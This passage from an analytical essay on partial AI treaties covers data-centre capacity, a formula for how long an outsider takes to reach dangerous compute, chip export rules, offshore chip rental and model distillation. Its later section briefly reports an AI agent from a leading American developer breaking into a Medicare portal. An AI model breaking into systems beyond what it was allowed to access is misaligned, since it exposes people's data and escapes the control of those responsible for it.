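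Australia can still do some things alone. Its government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Such a law could bind any company that does business in Australia, but a developer with no Australian customers could ignore it. The responsible minister has also asked for the data to be moved from the old portal to a better protected one, which would help even against that developer's agents.

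### What to count instead of states

A treaty's list of members is a poor guide to any of these risks. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates data-centre capacity, measured by power supply, at 56 gigawatts in the United States and more than 24 in China at the end of 2026. Its estimates are about 15 for the rest of Asia and the Pacific, about 14 for Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined, and about 2 for Latin America. The table uses these figures to compare two imaginary treaties with no members in common.

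| Measure | The United States and China only | Every state except those two |
|---|---|---|
| Share of UN members | 1% | 99% |
| Share of data-centre capacity | 72% | 28% |
| Frontier developers | Nearly all | Few |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | A small part | Most, if Taiwan takes part |

The capacity percentages are rough because they include data centres that do ordinary computing, and because a gigawatt of old chips does much less AI work than a gigawatt of new ones. The 2025 estimates used earlier for voting thresholds gave the two leaders about 90 per cent of AI computing power. Published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of fifteen, according to Everlyn and colleagues, so a treaty body that relied on open sources could badly misjudge how much capacity the treaty covers.

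The best measure of protection depends on the risk. For everyday accidents, it is the share of AI use that the treaty covers. For loss of control, the number of developers outside the treaty who could build a dangerous system matters more. Chip production indicates how quickly an outsider could gain that ability, so the treaty without either leader might have real influence despite covering few developers.

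The total computing power outside a treaty can also be misleading, because the risk depends on how it is divided among states. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 2 per cent of the world's AI computing power for three months. One outsider with 10 per cent could easily do the run. Fifty outsiders with 0.2 per cent each hold the same total, but at least ten would have to pool their chips to do it. A treaty body should therefore track the largest outsider's computing power as well as the total.

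### How long before an outsider reaches the danger

A treaty that can't stop an outsider may still delay a disaster. The length of the delay depends on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms that get the same result from fewer operations.

Let *R* be the factor by which an outsider's effective compute must still grow before it can build a dangerous system, and *g* the factor by which it grows each year. After *T* years it has grown by *g* multiplied by itself *T* times, so it reaches the danger when *g*^*T* = *R*. Taking logarithms gives

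*T* = ln *R* / ln *g*.

Suppose the parties stop at today's frontier, danger begins at ten times that level, and the outsider is at 5 per cent of it. The outsider must grow by a factor of 10 / 0.05, so *R* is 200. This takes 3.3 years if its compute grows fivefold each year and 7.6 years if its compute doubles each year. Better algorithms shorten both times. A threefold gain each year would raise *g* from 5 to 15 in the first case and from 2 to 6 in the second.

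These times overstate what the treaty achieves, because without it the leaders would have reached the danger point themselves. The table therefore shows each time minus the time the leaders would have taken, assuming that their compute would have grown fivefold each year and that they would have made the same gains from algorithms as the outsider.

| Outsider's yearly growth | Outsider reaches the danger after | Leaders would have reached it after | Delay |
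|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (compute only) | 3.3 years | 1.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 2 (compute only) | 7.6 years | 1.4 years | 6.2 years |
| 15 (5 × 3 for algorithms) | 2.0 years | 0.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 6 (2 × 3 for algorithms) | 3.0 years | 0.9 years | 2.1 years |

The rows with better algorithms are more realistic and show one or two years. That would be enough time to build an inspection system if governments had prepared one in advance, but few of the treaties discussed earlier went from signature to universal membership nearly that quickly.

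Nobody knows where the danger level is, but it doesn't affect the delay when an outsider grows as fast as the leaders would have. The delay is then the time by which the outsider trails them. If danger began at a hundred times the frontier instead of ten, the outsider growing fifteenfold a year would need 2.8 years to reach it, and the leaders would have needed 1.7 without the treaty, so the delay would still be 1.1 years.

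The starting point of 5 per cent may be too low if China stays out. Finke cites a seven-month lag for Chinese models, which at fifteenfold growth a year puts them at about 21 per cent of the frontier. *R* then falls from 200 to about 49, *T* falls to 1.4 years, and the delay is seven months. The same lag is a rough measure of how far open models trail, since several of the best Chinese models have open weights.

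That is close to what Scher and colleagues expect from an American halt alone. They expect a joint halt with China to cause a delay of a couple of years, which at fifteenfold annual growth would put the next outsider at less than half a per cent of the frontier. Open weights could shorten that delay, because a state that has never trained a large model can start from a published one.

The threefold gain from algorithms is also uncertain. The Chinese developer Z.AI recently claimed that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model), match models with two to three trillion. That would be a gain of 2.7 to 4 times, but in model size rather than training compute. Using those factors instead of three changes the outsider's time only from 2.0 years to between 1.8 and 2.0, or from 3.0 years to between 2.5 and 3.1.

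A treaty could slow these gains. Outsiders learn from the leaders' published research and models, and would have less of both to learn from if the leaders stopped frontier work. If the yearly gain from algorithms fell from threefold to 1.5-fold, the outsider would need 2.6 years if its compute grew fivefold a year, and 4.8 years if it only doubled each year.

### Data centres and rented chips

None of these figures account for restricted work moving to states outside the treaty, as some of it would in practice. American controls on selling chips to China are the best evidence of how this happens. They are not a treaty, but they show what companies do when they can't get chips at home.

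Many Chinese companies went to Southeast Asia. In August, Caijing, a Chinese business magazine, reported that contracted data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor had risen from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, since demand for data centres rose everywhere, but Chinese companies clearly used the region to train models. Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* cites a Financial Times report that both companies trained their latest models on rented Nvidia chips in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reports that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, later planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, worth over $2.5 billion.

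Renting chips abroad is harder to control than buying them because no chip crosses the border into the restricted country. Caijing describes a common compromise in which Chinese companies train models abroad and run the finished models at home. Some chips do still enter China. The Decoder relays a report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained models on thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips, while Jacobs says it relied on chips it stockpiled before the latest bans. Both accounts may be true, but of different models.

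A party that supplies the chips can act on this without the outsider's consent. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates that the limit equals about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would be about 108 times the limit.

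Sellers must find out who their customers' customers are, and a data centre's refusal to tell them counts as a warning sign. The rule can apply even to chips already installed abroad if the data centre changes how it uses them, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

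The rule would still be too loose to support a strict training ceiling. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 758 H100s would take less than six weeks to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in both Miotti's draft and MIRI's. The rule also doesn't cover chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States. A treaty would narrow this gap, because a party would have to stop forbidden runs on its own territory, whoever ordered them.

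The early effects of the rule suggest that withholding chips can slow a developer, though the effect may fade. Moonshot, a Chinese developer that rents most of its computing power abroad, expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each step takes twice as long, *T* in the formula doubles, so an outsider that would have needed two years would need four. Moonshot has meanwhile looked for computing power in Europe, where the new limit also applies.

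Larger companies are turning to Chinese chips. Tencent may move up to half of its 2027 budget for Nvidia chips to domestic suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Chinese factories can't yet meet the demand. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers, and Tencent's total spending will probably fall next year. These reports rely on unnamed sources and cover only the rule's first two weeks, but they suggest slower growth now and a better-funded domestic industry later.

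Even a temporary slowdown has value. Ignoring algorithmic progress, an outsider that starts with 5 per cent of the frontier's compute and grows it fivefold each year would reach the dangerous level in 3.3 years. If chip controls limited it to doubling its compute each year for the first three years, after which its own factories allowed fivefold growth, it would take 5.0 years.

### Staff and copied models

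People are harder to restrict than chips. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research they want to ban, so even a small group that left would matter. There is little direct evidence of researchers moving to escape limits on AI. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and core engineers from China to Singapore in 2025, but either access to technology or access to foreign investors and customers could explain the move. A large company might be able to move a project between offices without anyone emigrating. ByteDance, for example, already has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle.

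Parties can forbid their own citizens to work on banned projects abroad, as MIRI's draft does, though this is hard to enforce against someone who never comes home. They can also pay researchers to do other work. In the 1990s the United States, the European Union and Japan funded civilian work for former Soviet weapons scientists through a centre in Moscow, partly to keep them from selling their skills. A similar programme for AI researchers would cost more because frontier developers pay high salaries.

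Copied models may be the most serious form of leakage. In distillation, a developer trains its model on answers from a stronger one. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fake accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, as Chiacu, Sanders and Rozen report in *US accuses Chinas Moonshot of stealing from Anthropics Fable*. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which makes the copying hard to spot. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to make its Kimi K3. China's embassy called the accusation "entirely unfounded", and Moonshot has credited its own changes to the model's design.

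Copying a model doesn't necessarily reproduce all of its abilities. According to a US diplomatic cable quoted by Chiacu and colleagues, distilled models match the originals on some tests but not in full performance. American developers have also become better at blocking copying. The Business Times reports that their safeguards are part of the reason Z.AI is late with its next flagship model, so parties have at least some power to limit copying without the outsider's help.

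Parties to a treaty can stop their own companies from publishing dangerous weights, but the treaty gives them almost no protection once an outsider has published a model, because they can't withdraw it. The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* (2026) reports that American models' share of downloads from sites such as Hugging Face fell from 60 per cent to 16 per cent in four years as developers switched to cheap Chinese ones. Semafor's technology editor says in *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* that software can't be stopped at a border, so countries have to strengthen their own defences.

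If the outsider at 5 per cent could steal a frontier model and build on it as if it had trained the model itself, *R* in the formula would fall from 200 to 10. At fifteenfold growth, the outsider would reach the danger in 0.9 years, just when the leaders would have without the treaty, so the treaty would cause no delay. A real thief would take longer, since it would still have only its own chips for further training. Even so, a treaty that freezes the frontier should require developers to guard their existing models, because those models account for most of the lead that the delay depends on.

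### When partial restraint backfires

Under a partial treaty, careful developers may stop while a careless one builds the most dangerous systems first. Bessent's case for keeping the American lead rests on a similar worry. He said Chinese models were already being used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times. On this view, a leader that pauses gives up its influence over how the most dangerous systems are built, and possibly the means to defend against them, in exchange for a delay of about a year.

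Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the leaders reach the danger level first and 30 per cent if the outsider does. The parties hope to use the delay to bring the outsider into the treaty or give it better safety methods, which would cut the chance to 3 per cent. The treaty then lowers the overall risk only if the parties have more than a 74 per cent chance of succeeding. If the risk with the outsider first is 15 per cent instead of 30, they need only a 42 per cent chance. If the outsider is no more careless than the leaders, any chance of success makes the treaty worthwhile.

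Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how careless the outsider is, and there is little evidence about that. Chinese developers publish weights that nobody can withdraw, which supports the pessimists. But the agent that broke into the Medicare portal came from a leading American company, which took almost a month to report what it had found, so it is hard to be confident that a leader would be three times as safe as its rivals.

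Supporters of partial treaties can also point out that an outsider's progress depends partly on the leaders' work. If the leaders stop, the outsider has no better model to distil and less new research to read, and if they control the chips, its compute grows more slowly. It would then have to overtake them mostly through its own work. Z.AI's and Moonshot's delays are modest evidence for this. Meanwhile, the parties would have fewer everyday accidents from the start, and inspectors would gain experience before the most difficult states joined.

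The strength of these arguments depends on which states found the treaty. If the United States stopped alone, or with other democracies, the main outsider would be China, which would be about seven months behind and building its own chip industry, so there would be a serious risk of losing the lead to it. If the United States and China both stopped, the next outsider would be much further behind and would depend on chips that the parties and their partners could withhold. Even with many states missing, a ceiling is probably worth having if it binds both leaders, but probably not if it binds only one.

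A leader acting alone could still slow down a little. With a seven-month lead, it could spend three extra months testing one new model and remain ahead, but it would lose the lead if it did this with every model. A treaty among a few states could similarly slow its members by capping their training runs at some multiple of the largest run known outside the treaty. The members would keep a margin over outsiders while holding back from the largest runs they could afford. But larger runs by outsiders would raise the cap for all members, and a hidden run could leave the cap too low to preserve the margin.
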